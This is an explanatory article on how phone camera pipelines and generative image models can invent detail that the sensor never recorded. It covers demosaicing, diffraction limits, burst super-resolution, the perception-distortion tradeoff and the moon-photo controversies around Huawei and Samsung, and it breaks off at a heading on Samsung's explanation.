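# When phone cameras invent detail that was never captured

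## How does a phone make a photo from what its sensor records?

A phone computes each photo from the readings of a small sensor. In recent phones, part of that computation uses learned image models, which can add detail that the sensor never recorded. *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images* (Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car whose licence plate, DEF-8765, is too far away for the lens to resolve. The saved photo shows a sharp, legible number, but its first digit is 6 instead of 8.

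Conventional digital zoom would have left the plate blurred. Tracing how the phone turns light into a saved file helps explain where the sharp but wrong digit came from.

### From lens to saved file

Light passes through the lens and lands on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells that turn it into electric charge. One cell usually corresponds to one pixel. The cells respond to the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. The usual pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975, puts two green filters, one red and one blue over every block of four pixels. Green gets the extra filter because human eyes are more sensitive to it. The camera then converts the charges into a grid of numbers called a RAW image. This image isn't ready to view because each pixel has a value for only one colour.

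A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), turns the sensor's data into a photo in milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual order of the steps, though manufacturers vary it. The ISP starts by subtracting the small signal that the sensor produces even in total darkness, filling in dead pixels from their neighbours, and brightening the edges of the frame, where less light arrives.

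The next step, demosaicing, fills in the two missing colours at every pixel. At a red pixel, for example, the ISP estimates green from the surrounding green pixels, weighting them to avoid blurring across an edge. A 12-megapixel photo therefore contains 12 million colour values that the sensor measured and 24 million that the ISP estimated.

White balance corrects for the colour of the light. The ISP estimates how the sensor responds to the light source and divides each colour channel by that response, so that white paper looks white under a yellowish bulb. This step can make a photo's colours misleading without inventing anything. During California's wildfires, for example, cameras tuned for normal conditions largely failed to capture the dark orange of the smoke-filled sky.

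Tone mapping then compresses the range of brightness, because a typical phone's sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels and a standard JPEG file stores only 256 per colour. The ISP does this by applying a curve, which often also raises the contrast. It adjusts colours at this stage too, partly to suit the look the manufacturer prefers. Cameras made for Asian and South American markets often produce slightly more vivid photos than those made for Europe and North America.

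Every sensor reading also contains noise, meaning random variation, some of it unavoidable because light arrives in discrete photons. To reduce it, the ISP replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels that lie close to it or resemble it. If the averaging is too strong, fine texture disappears along with the noise. Sharpening pushes the other way. A common method, unsharp masking, blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy to isolate edges and texture, and adds a fraction of the difference back:

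$$u_{\text{sharp}} = u + \kappa\,(u - G u)$$

Here $u$ is the image, $G$ the blur and $\kappa$ the strength. Edges gain contrast, but everything in the result comes from $u$.

If the user has zoomed in further than the lens can, the ISP crops the middle of the frame and enlarges it, traditionally by interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the old ones nearby. Finally, the ISP compresses the picture. At one byte per colour value, a 12-megapixel image takes 36 megabytes. Compression reduces that to between two and four megabytes but loses some fine detail.

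### Two limits on real detail

None of these steps can bring back detail that never reached the sensor's readings. Two physical limits decide how much does.

One limit is diffraction, the slight spreading of light as it passes through an opening, which makes a single point in the scene land on the sensor as a small spot. A lens cannot cleanly separate two points if the angle between them is smaller than about $1.22\,\lambda/D$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $D$ is the width of the opening. For a phone camera with an opening of 2.5 millimetres, and green light with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, points 100 metres away blur together if they are less than about 2.7 centimetres apart. The strokes of the characters on a licence plate are narrower than that. A large camera with an opening of 25 millimetres could separate points 2.7 millimetres apart at the same distance.

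The other limit is sampling. The sensor reads the image only at intervals, one pixel apart. If the same phone has a focal length of 4.5 millimetres and pixels 1.5 micrometres wide, each pixel covers 3.3 centimetres of the scene at 100 metres, and a character five centimetres wide spans a pixel and a half. Patterns too fine for the pixel grid show up as false, coarser patterns. This effect, called aliasing, causes the shimmering bands seen on striped shirts on television.

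Phones reach both limits early because they are thin. A modern phone's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, about one forty-third the area of the 36 by 24 millimetre sensor in many digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) cameras, the large kind with interchangeable lenses. A thin body also leaves little room for a long focal length, which is what magnifies a distant object. Some makers gain length by folding the light path. The telephoto camera of Google's Pixel 7 Pro, for example, lies sideways inside the phone (McHugh-Johnson, 2023, *How Pixel's Super Res Zoom works*). Folding doesn't enlarge the opening, though, and a small opening also means less light and more noise. A phone gathers about a hundredth of the light that a DSLR does, by the estimate of Delbracio and colleagues, but has about a hundred times the computing power.

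### How a burst of frames gains real detail

The most productive use of that computing power has been merging several pictures into one. *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* (Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues, 2016) introduced Google's HDR+, which was among the earliest such systems to reach a mass market. HDR+ captures a quick burst of RAW frames, all at the same exposure, which is deliberately too dark.

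Keeping the frames dark protects the highlights, because once a pixel has filled with charge, it gives the same maximum reading however much more light arrives, and no later processing can recover the difference. Dark areas are noisy, but averaging frames reduces the noise. As the online MIT textbook chapter *Application to cell phones* explains, merging $N$ well-aligned frames divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$, so eight frames cut it to roughly a third. HDR+ can therefore brighten the shadows afterwards without the grain a single frame would show.

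People and leaves move during a burst, so simply averaging the frames would produce ghosts. HDR+ divides one frame, the reference, into small tiles and searches the other frames for a match to each tile. It averages two tiles if noise could explain the difference between them, but keeps only the reference tile, which is noisier than an average would be, if they differ by much more.

Google introduced Super Res Zoom with the Pixel 3 in 2018. It combines frames to gain detail that no single frame contains, whereas HDR+ cleans up detail already in each frame. *See Better and Further with Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3* (Wronski and Milanfar, 2018) explains the principle with an idealised burst of four frames, in which one frame is shifted exactly one pixel sideways, another one pixel downwards, and a third one pixel in both directions. Across the burst, the sensor records each point of the scene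 once through a red filter, once through a blue one and twice through green ones, so demosaicing is unnecessary. Shifts of a fraction of a pixel also give readings between the original grid points.

The shifts come naturally from the movement of the user's hand. Wronski, Garcia-Dorado and colleagues (2019), in *Handheld Multi-Frame Super-Resolution*, examined 86 bursts that ten people had taken in ordinary use. They found that rotation of the phone moved the image in no preferred direction, with a standard deviation of 0.89 pixels. When a Pixel 3 is on a tripod, it moves its stabilising optics slightly to imitate hand tremor.

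After aligning the frames, the software computes each colour value of the output as a weighted average:

$$C(x,y) = \frac{\sum_n \sum_i c_{n,i}\, w_{n,i}\, R_n}{\sum_n \sum_i w_{n,i}\, R_n}$$

The only values averaged are the $c_{n,i}$, which are sensor readings of that colour near the point $(x,y)$ in frame $n$. The weight $w_{n,i}$ is larger for readings close to the point and, near an edge, for readings along the edge rather than across it. $R_n$ drops towards zero where frame $n$ seems misaligned with the reference frame.

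The method works only if the lens passes on finer detail than the pixels can sample, so that the frames contain aliasing. Phones of that period met this condition by a small margin. On the Pixel 3 and the iPhone X, a point of light makes a spot 1.5 to 1.8 pixels wide, and the aliasing would disappear at two pixels. The gain is therefore modest. Wronski and colleagues photographed a standard chart with a Pixel 3 and found a clear improvement at 1.5× zoom, a small one up to 2×, and none beyond. Google had made a slightly stronger claim in its announcement the year before, crediting the burst with most of the added resolution at "2-3x". Poor light reduces the gain further because noise hides the small differences between frames. Merging can also create false patterns when the software treats ripples on water or trembling leaves as fine detail.

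### Measured, estimated and invented

A phone photo contains up to three kinds of content. Some is measured, meaning it is based on the sensor's reading at that pixel. A larger part is estimated from readings at neighbouring pixels, as in demosaicing, or from other frames in the burst. In some photos, the rest is invented, meaning that a model used patterns it learned in training to supply detail that the readings did not determine.

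To separate estimates from inventions, suppose someone swaps the 8 on the distant plate for a 6. If the swap would change the sensor's readings by more than the noise, a good enough method could tell the digits apart, and the digit in the photo can be an estimate. If both digits would produce the same readings, no method could tell them apart from the readings alone, and any sharp digit in the photo is invented, even if it happens to be right.

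*Single-Image Computational Photography*, another chapter of the MIT textbook, draws a similar line between reconstruction and hallucination. It counts a detail as reconstruction if it was "genuinely measured somewhere", whether in a shifted frame, in a pattern that the lens weakened but didn't destroy, or elsewhere in the same image. The last source is the least safe, because a digit copied from one end of a license plate to the other could be wrong in its new place even though it was measured.

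Some software falls between estimating detail and inventing it. The Pixel 3 used a method called RAISR to enlarge pictures beyond what the burst allowed. RAISR uses a set of small filters learned from pairs of low- and high-resolution pictures, and applies to each pixel the filter that suits the local edge. The output is still an estimate, because it is a weighted sum of nearby readings, but the weights reflect what edges looked like in the training pictures. Wronski and Milanfar wrote that such upscalers, including their own, can magnify edges and even synthesise some textures, but "cannot recover natural high-resolution details".

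### Where learned modules have entered the ISP

In 2021, Delbracio and colleagues wrote that phone photography had advanced mostly without deep neural networks, which needed too much computing power and memory and sometimes produced intolerable artefacts. By 2023, however, the Pixel 7 Pro was using a neural network to enhance detail beyond 20× zoom. According to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, the current Pixel 11 Pro merges a burst of frames for zoom up to 30×, and from 30× to 120× it uses generative AI to rebuild the distant image with new pixels.

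Phones can also use networks for steps other than zoom. Punnappurath and colleagues distinguish five designs for an ISP. The traditional one uses only hand-designed signal processing. Another uses a single network to turn the RAW image into the finished photo. This design is common in research competitions but hard to inspect or adjust. Other designs divide the work between networks. CameraNet has one network to restore the signal and another to adjust colour and tone, while DeepFlexISP, which won a competition in night photography, has separate networks for noise, white balance and final rendering. Most actual devices use a hybrid, in which engineers have replaced one or more of the traditional processing steps with networks and kept the rest.

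In a hybrid, whether a photo contains invented detail depends on which blocks are learned and how engineers trained them. Networks trained only to match a true image may blur or distort, while those also trained to produce realistic-looking images are prone to inventing detail. Punnappurath and colleagues trace an example through one such ISP. A generative demosaicing block invents detail around the windows of a building. The colour block adds no detail, but an enhancement block then adds texture to parts of the sky and walls that were too bright or too dark for the sensor to record any. Finally, a conventional block sharpens and compresses the image.

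Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* that the first stages of an ISP aim to recover the signal accurately, whereas zoom and low-light enhancement come near the end and are more likely to add false content. They consider most of this content harmless, such as crisper edges and texture. The risk grows with the zoom factor, and in their example an R on a licence plate has turned into an A and an M into an N.

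Saving the RAW image avoids the late stages of this processing, but on many phones the file is not the single grid of readings that "RAW" originally meant. Even in single-photo mode, these phones first align and merge a burst of images, then store the composite as RAW because it has less noise and a wider range of tones. Punnappurath and colleagues warn that if a generative model does the merging, the RAW file may itself contain invented detail.

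## Why do image models invent detail?

Image models invent detail because a sensor's readings usually fit many different scenes, and training rewards them for producing a single sharp picture.

### Many scenes fit the same readings

Researchers call the task of working back from a camera's readings to the scene an inverse problem, and usually write it as

$$y = Ax + n$$

Here $x$ is the picture an ideal camera would have taken, written as a list of pixel values. $A$ describes how the real camera's lens blurs that picture and its sensor samples it at intervals. $n$ is the noise, and $y$ is the sensor's readings. The phone has to estimate $x$ from $y$ and an approximate model of $A$.

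$A$ destroys information. Suppose one sensor pixel covers two slats of a distant fence and records their average brightness on a scale from 0 to 100. A reading of 50 could come from two grey slats, or from a black slat and a white one in either order. More generally, if $z$ is a pattern for which $Az = 0$, then $A(x+z) = Ax$, so the scenes $x$ and $x+z$ give identical readings. There are many such patterns. A model that enlarges a picture fourfold in each direction has to produce sixteen pixel values for every one it receives.

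Whatever $A$ has destroyed must therefore come from somewhere else, and in a learned model it comes from the training photos. Bayes' rule shows how the two sources combine:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The term $p(y \mid x)$ measures how well a scene fits the readings, and $p(x)$, the prior, measures how common such scenes are. All three fences fit the reading equally well, so only the prior can distinguish them. A prior learned from photos may correctly favor fences with slats, but it contains no information about which slat of this fence is the dark one.

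### What the training rewards

The rule gives a probability to every possible scene, but the phone has to save one picture. Which picture it saves depends on the loss function, the number the model is trained to minimize.

A reconstruction loss penalises the difference between the output and the true picture, pixel by pixel. The common version squares the difference. If a model outputs the picture $c$, its expected squared error is

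$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-c\|^2 \mid y\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\mu\|^2 \mid y\big] + \|\mu-c\|^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the scenes that fit the readings, each weighted by its probability. The model can't change the first term on the right. It can bring the second to zero by outputting $\mu$, so that is what training pushes it towards. But the average of several sharp pictures is rarely sharp. If black-white and white-black fences are equally likely, their average is a plain grey one.

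A perceptual loss passes the output and the true picture through another network and compares the features that this network extracts, such as textures and shapes. Convincing leaves in slightly wrong places can then score better than a green smear. An adversarial loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the model's outputs from real photos. The model pays a penalty whenever the discriminator succeeds, and a smear is easy to spot. Engineers usually combine the two aims:

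$$\ell = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{adv}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on realism. Punnappurath and colleagues point out that perceptual and adversarial losses are meant to improve how the result looks "regardless of the underlying signal", and that designers choose the balance.

A diffusion model learns to predict a clean picture from a noisy one, often by minimizing squared error, so each prediction is an average of possible clean pictures. To produce a picture, the software starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the camera's readings. Each step narrows the range of pictures that the next prediction averages over, until one sharp picture remains. Different starting noise can lead to a different sharp picture from the same readings.

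### An 8 or a B

Suppose a blurred character on a licence plate is an 8 with probability 0.6 and a B with probability 0.4. Let $s$ be the squared difference, summed over all pixels, between a sharp 8 and a sharp B.

A model that outputs the average produces a blend of 60% "8" and 40% "B". If the character is an "8", the squared error is $0.4^2 s = 0.16s$, and if it is a "B", the squared error is $0.6^2 s = 0.36s$. The expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.16s + 0.4 \times 0.36s = 0.24s$.

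A model that always picks the likelier character shows a sharp 8. It is wrong 40% of the time, and each mistake has an error of $s$, so its expected error is $0.4s$.

A model that samples each character in proportion to its probability shows an 8 in 60% of cases and a B in the other 40%, whichever the character really is. It shows an 8 for a B in 24% of cases ($0.6 \times 0.4$) and a B for an 8 in another 24% ($0.4 \times 0.6$), so it is wrong 48% of the time. Its expected error is $0.48s$, twice that of the average.

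| Method | What the viewer sees | Wrong character | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A blur between 8 and B | None shown clearly | $0.24s$ |
| Always the likelier | A sharp 8 | 40% | $0.40s$ |
| Sampling in proportion | A sharp 8 or a sharp B | 48% | $0.48s$ |

Sampling is the least accurate of the three, but over many photos it is the only one that produces the same mix of 8s and Bs as the real plates. Averaging is the only one that shows the viewer that the character was uncertain, because a sharp 8 looks the same whether its probability was 60% or 99%.

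### The trade-off between accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the conflict in this example is general. Their paper, presented at a computer vision conference in 2018, is the founding result on the subject. It separates two qualities that people easily confuse. Distortion is the average difference between a restored picture and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored pictures, as a collection, resemble natural ones, whether or not they match their originals. If the two collections have the same statistics, even an ideal judge can do no better than chance at telling restored pictures from real ones.

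Blau and Michaeli then asked how realistic the output can be if the distortion may not exceed $D$:

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X \mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D$$

$X$ is the original picture and $\hat X$ the restored one, $\Delta$ measures the distortion, and $d$ measures how far the statistics of restored pictures are from those of natural ones. The minimum is taken over every possible restoration method. $P(D)$ provably never rises as $D$ grows. For the usual choices of $d$ the curve is also convex, so the closer a method gets to the best possible accuracy or realism, the more of the other it loses with each further gain. A method that has reached the sloping part of the curve can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate.

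The result holds for every measure of distortion, so a better measure would not remove the trade-off, though Blau and Michaeli found it milder for measures that compare content instead of pixels. They also proved that, for squared error, sampling from the possible scenes in proportion to their probability gives perfect realism at exactly twice the minimum error. This explains the factor of two in the 8-or-B example, though another method may achieve the same realism with less error.

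They tested the idea on noisy images of handwritten digits, training a series of networks with $\lambda$ set between 0 and 0.3. As $\lambda$ rose, the outputs gradually went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. Always choosing the most likely image didn't give natural-looking results either, because some images in the collection were blank, and as the noise increased, a blank image became the most likely answer for more and more of the digits.

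Later work has filled in the curve. Freirich and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived its exact shape for squared error, with realism measured by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least change needed to turn one collection of pictures into another:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\ 0\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the error of the average, $P^*$ is how far the averages are from natural pictures, and $P$ is the distance the designer will accept. For each $P$, the best method blends the average with a perfectly realistic picture. For the ambiguous character, an equal blend has an expected error of $0.30s$, only a quarter above the minimum, but it already looks more like one of the two characters than the other.

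In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) built a single network with a setting that moves the output along this range, so designers do not need to train a new model for each point. They proved that the network follows the best possible curve exactly for a simple bell-shaped distribution, and found similar behaviour on photos of human and animal faces. The amount of detail a camera invents could therefore be adjustable.

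*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit on uncertainty rather than error. It defines a problem's inherent uncertainty as the spread of scenes that remain possible given the readings, and proves that perfectly realistic outputs have at least twice that uncertainty.

These theorems describe what happens when the readings fit several possible scenes, and the size of the penalty depends on how many fit. A longer lens or a well-merged burst lowers $D^*$ and the whole curve with it. If only one scene fits the readings, the average and the sample are the same sharp picture, so the theorems don't imply that sharp detail is wrong in itself.

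Networks trained only with a reconstruction loss can also invent detail. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, trained networks to sharpen blurred telescope images of galaxies. One common design, a U-Net, produced textures that were absent from the true images, even though it was trained only to minimize squared error. Two other designs trained the same way showed no noticeable inventions. A perfect network trained this way would output the average of the plausible images, but a real one only approximates that average. This weakens Punnappurath and colleagues' assumption that camera modules trained purely for reconstruction add no false content.

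### From one character to a whole plate

Small doubts about single characters add up quickly. If a model gets each character right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all seven characters on a plate are right is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

For the whole plate to be right 95% of the time, each character would need to be right about 99.3% of the time.

*ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to read 3,000 real Brazilian plates with software. Teams received five small, poor images of each seven-character plate, and an answer counted only if every character was right. The winning team read 82.13% of the plates, and the average across the 99 teams was 61.3%. If errors were independent, the winner's score would mean about 97% accuracy per character. The images came from a fixed roadside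 camera, so the figures don't apply directly to phones.

The contest also recorded how confident each program was in its answers. The winner's average confidence was only 6.67 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the third-placed team's gap was 2.38 points. With gaps this small, confidence scores would be a poor basis for warning a user that a particular plate is doubtful.

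Learned priors can help, though. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) ran the same reading software on images of distant plates before and after enlarging them with a network built for plates. The software read 1.7% of the original images correctly and 31.1% of the enlarged ones. The network couldn't add information about a particular plate, but it had learned the fonts and layouts, and could turn faint traces into shapes that the software recognised. Enlarging five images of each plate and taking a vote on each character raised the figure to 44.7%, which still left more than half of the plates without a correct reading.

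### Words, plates and codes that changed

Invented detail does more harm to text than to most subjects, because a small change of shape can turn one letter into another. *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced the term "text-image hallucination" for the plausible but incorrect lettering that diffusion models often produce.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, distinguish two reasons why models get text wrong. Sometimes the image holds too little evidence and the model's learned expectations override it, and sometimes the font, script or layout is unfamiliar to the model. Their remedy is to leave doubtful text blurred. At each step of the diffusion process, a detector marks text that is likely to come out wrong, and the software pulls those areas back towards a plain, non-generative enlargement while the rest of the picture becomes sharp. This raised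 the precision of text recognition by up to 17.68 percentage points without making the pictures look worse.

Masud and colleagues collected examples of such failures while testing a method for recovering the unenhanced picture. On the licence plate where R had become A and M had become N, the 8 also came to look like a B. On another plate, a model for enlarging text turned GQB into 608. The same model changed 争渡 to 争澳 in a line of Chinese. It also changed "mail" to "mall" in a real photo of a distant page, and a closer photo confirmed that the word was "mail".

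Dark photos cause similar problems. One enhancement model made a dark picture of a QR code more attractive, but the code no longer scanned. In another dark picture, an "i" became an "l". Models can also remove things, as in one enlarged photo where the strap of a bag disappeared.

These examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. Masud and colleagues say they hand-picked the GQB plate and the Chinese text. They also used publicly available models and image collections, because outsiders can rarely access the intermediate images inside a phone's image signal processor. A manufacturer's own model might do better or worse.

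### Attempts to measure invented detail

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how often a model invents detail. Li and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on a common framework" for detecting and quantifying hallucinations. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a hallucination.

In *Hallucination Score*, Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) count content as hallucinated if it could not plausibly have produced the low-resolution image. Content that merely differs from the true picture counts only to the extent that it looks out of place or changes the meaning of the scene. Under this definition, invented grass that nobody would notice is acceptable. They had the AI model GPT-4o and 11 people rate hallucination in 276 enlarged images from 1 to 5. The model's ratings differed from the human average about as much as individual people's did. Ren and colleagues, most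 of them at Samsung, concluded that the generative models of the time "cannot be trusted to output acceptable details" for digital zoom on phones.

CHEM, the measure that Li and colleagues propose, instead looks for errors larger than a model's usual ones. It first splits each picture into wavelets, which are small patterns of edge and texture at different positions and scales. Using pictures whose true versions are known, it then works out, for each pattern $j$, a margin $R_j$ that covers the model's error 99% of the time. The score is the average amount by which errors exceed the margin:

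$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(|\hat{x}_j - x_j| - R_j,\ 0\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the strength of the pattern in the model's output and $x_j$ its strength in the true picture. In practice, Li and colleagues also cap each excess so that one extreme error cannot dominate. On fourfold enlargements of ordinary photos, CHEM ranked the models differently from squared error. A diffusion method that looked good on average error did poorly, and a model that had seemed worse came out among the best. One weakness is that the margins come from the model's own errors, so a mistake that it makes often can widen the margin and partly escape the count.

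Li and colleagues also compared CHEM with a "null-space" map, a medical imaging method for finding errors in the patterns that $A$ wipes out. This map comes closer to measuring detail that the readings did not determine. For one galaxy image, they took the 10% of pixels that each method flagged most strongly. Of the pixels flagged by either method, only 9 to 10% were flagged by both, against about 5% expected by chance. For the top 1% of pixels, the overlap was 3 to 5%, still small but well above the 0.5% expected by chance.

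In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to compare 540 outputs from six generative models with the true pictures and rate how much each model had hallucinated. Standard measures of image quality correlated only weakly with these ratings. The best had a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a popular score for visual quality had a correlation of about zero.

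Ryou and colleagues' own measure reached 0.62. A model that handles both images and text writes questions and short answers about the true picture, such as what a sign says or what texture a wall has. The measure then calculates how much less probable those answers become when the model is given the enlarged picture instead, which reveals lost or altered details. Writing the questions about the enlarged picture and checking the answers against the true one reveals additions. By this measure, plain interpolation did better than all six generative models on two sets of test photos. Ryou and colleagues then retrained one of the six to lower its score, and it overtook interpolation while also improving on the usual quality measures, so better training can prevent some invention.

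All three measures need the true sharp picture for comparison, and a phone in use doesn't have one. *HalluGen* (2025) uses a diffusion model to plant known errors in medical, industrial and everyday images. Researchers use the results to train detectors that can check a restored picture without the original.

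## Did phones fake their photos of the moon?

Some phones did add lunar detail that their sensors had not recorded. A home experiment in 2023 showed a Samsung phone doing this, and Xiaomi phones added craters to the sun in photos of the August 2026 solar eclipse. The evidence against Huawei, which was accused first, is weaker. The moon is convenient for such tests because anyone can download a sharp picture of it, degrade the picture in a known way, photograph the result, and check whether the phone adds detail.

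People who called these photos fake meant different things. The phone might store a finished image of the moon and paste it into the photo, or it might use a neural network, trained on many moon photos, to fill in craters where they are likely to be. The phone makers often seemed to be describing something closer to ordinary sharpening, which would not invent detail as the other two methods would.

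### How much of the moon a phone can resolve

Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra, the phone in the 2023 experiment, has a telephoto camera with 10× optical zoom. DXOMARK's *Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra Camera test* lists an aperture of f/4.9, pixels 1.12 micrometres wide, and a focal length equivalent to 230 millimetres. That is the focal length a camera with a 36 by 24 millimetre sensor would need for the same view. The phone's sensor is about 8.5 times smaller across, so the real focal length is about 27 millimetres. Dividing that by 4.9 gives a lens opening about 5.5 millimetres wide.

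The diffraction formula then gives the smallest angle the lens can resolve in green light:

$$\frac{1.22\,\lambda}{D} = \frac{1.22 \times 0.00055\ \text{mm}}{5.5\ \text{mm}} \approx 0.000122\ \text{radians} \approx 25\ \text{arcseconds}$$

An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the moon is about 1,870 arcseconds wide. The lens can therefore resolve about

$$\frac{1870}{25} \approx 75$$

points across the moon, each covering some 46 kilometres of its surface. Copernicus, one of the most conspicuous craters, is 93 kilometres wide, or two points. An unaided photo could show the moon's dark plains and a few bright smudges for the largest craters, but not crisp crater rims.

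Sharpening can bring out patterns slightly finer than this 25-arcsecond limit, but the lens passes no detail finer than about 20 arcseconds. Merging a burst can't add much resolution here, because the moon is about 220 pixels wide on the sensor and the pixel grid is already three times finer than the detail the lens delivers.

At 100× zoom, the saved 12-megapixel photo shows a moon about 2,400 pixels wide. Each point the lens could resolve fills a patch 32 pixels across, so any fine texture inside that patch must come from somewhere other than the lens.

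### Huawei's Moon Mode

The argument began in 2019 with Huawei's P30 Pro. When a user zoomed in on the moon, the phone recognised it and suggested a setting called Moon Mode. That April, a Chinese technology columnist, Wang Yue, photographed the moon from several angles and tried the mode on other objects. He concluded that the phone was inserting existing images of the moon. Android Authority's *HUAWEI P30 Pro 'Moon Mode' stirs controversy* (2019) found his examples convincing but could not reproduce them on its own P30 Pro.

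Huawei replied that the mode "does not in any way replace the image", because its camera software recognised over 1,300 kinds of scene and storing pictures for them all would take too much space. This is a poor argument, because the phone would only need a stored picture of the moon, which would take up very little space.

Quartz, which names the columnist as Wang Yuekun, reported that the review site FView soon fired him for what the site called a "serious mistake". In June, FView's founder, Peng Lin, made much the same accusation in a 25-minute video. He argued that the P30 Pro's camera could not have captured such detail and that Huawei was wrong to credit it to the phone's 50× zoom. He wanted Huawei to label the added detail in its advertising and on the phone, and planned to sue as an individual consumer.

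Peng's optical argument is sound, but it doesn't show whether the phone used a pasted picture or a trained model. Wang's tests could have distinguished the two if others had managed to repeat them. Some later articles still treated the matter as settled. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023), for example, states as fact that Huawei laid a stored image over users' photos.

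### The first investigation of Samsung

In January 2021, a reviewer for the technology magazine Input photographed the moon with Samsung's new Galaxy S21 Ultra at 100× zoom, and the photo showed craters. An iPhone 12 Pro Max produced a featureless white disc. Readers suspected a trick, and one YouTuber posted a video in which the Samsung phone seemed to add lunar texture to an object that only looked like the moon.

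The reviewer tried to reproduce this with a clove of garlic on a black background, then with a picture of the moon on a monitor. Neither gained any texture. A colleague tried a ping-pong ball on a black blanket, and also lit it from below, with the same result. These failures show that the phone did not put craters on every pale, round thing, but not what it did once it had recognised the moon.

Max Weinbach, a writer known for leaks about Samsung's products, searched the camera app's code and found no stored pictures or textures of the moon, which is evidence against the idea that the phone pasted one in. He did find a function called "SetMoonWeight" in a super-resolution component from the software company ArcSoft, and guessed that it belonged to a model trained specifically for the moon. Samsung declined to discuss the component.

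Finally, the reviewer photographed the moon with a Sony camera and a 600-millimetre lens, and laid that photo over the phone's. The craters lined up almost perfectly. Input took this as proof that the phone had not used a stored picture, because matching one so exactly would require very precise measurements.

The match is weaker evidence than that, but it does count for something. Software can easily shift, resize and rotate a stored picture to fit a disc, but it can't so easily correct for libration, the slow wobble that turns the moon's face by up to about eight degrees as seen from Earth. Libration can move features at the centre of the disc by around 130 arcseconds, or 7% of the moon's width, so a single stored picture would fail to line up on most nights. A trained model's output would line up, because the model builds on the blurred features that the camera recorded.

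The phone's photo showed crisper craters than the Sony's, even though the moon was about 1,200 pixels wide on the Sony's sensor. That should have aroused more suspicion, although the reviewer had trouble focusing the Sony in the cold, which may explain part of the difference. Input counted a photo as fake only if it contained imagery taken from another photo, so a photo could count as real no matter how much detail a trained model had added. On that basis, it concluded that Samsung's photos were "most definitely not fake".

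Samsung argued to Input that it used no overlays or "texture effects", since these would put the wrong texture on any object the software misidentified. It also said that its AI used "contextual assumption" to piece the information together, which comes close to describing a model that fills gaps from what it has learned.

### The blurred moon

On 10 March 2023, the Reddit user ibreakphotos published a better experiment. The user downloaded a sharp picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. According to Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023), the user displayed an enlarged copy on a monitor. Wccftech's *Samsung’s Moon Shots Using The Company’s ‘Space Zoom’ Technology Are Fake* puts the enlargement at four times. With the lights off, the user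 went to the other end of the room, zoomed in with a Galaxy S23 Ultra and took a photo. The photo showed a sharp moon with craters that were not on the screen.

This result rules out ordinary sharpening. Shrinking the picture to 170 pixels left roughly as much detail as the phone's lens could resolve on the real moon, and the blur then removed most of that. Software can partly reverse a blur, but it can't recover detail lost in the shrinking. Merging frames doesn't help either, because every frame shows the same blurred picture. According to MacRumors, the user also clipped the highlights, turning everything above a certain brightness into the same white, so those areas had no detail to sharpen.

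Two follow-up tests also suggest that the phone was doing more than sharpening the image. HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* describes a test in which the screen showed two blurred moons, one full and one half. The phone added detail to the full moon and left the other blurred, although a general sharpening step would have treated both alike. Android Authority (2023) reported a test in which the user pasted a plain grey square onto the blurred moon. The phone added lunar texture to the square too, even though a plain square has no contrast for sharpening to strengthen.

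Neither follow-up shows whether the phone used a trained model or pasted in a picture. Either method would alter only the object that the phone had identified as the moon, and a semi-transparent overlay would add texture to a grey square just as a model would.

Other people had mixed success repeating the main experiment. PhoneArena's *Concluded* reports that photographing the same blurred image from across a room at 20× zoom gave a result that looked even less like the moon than the original. From farther back, at about 50×, the phone produced a full moon with craters. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its author and more than half a dozen colleagues all failed. It suggests differences in software version, room lighting, blur or monitor as possible reasons.

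Zoom level may be another factor. Samsung says its moon processing applies at 25× or higher, which would explain both of PhoneArena's results. The failures mean that the effect depends on conditions, so nobody can tell from these tests how often it occurs. The successful tests still show that the phone added detail, because sharpening alone could not have produced those craters.

### Samsung's explanation

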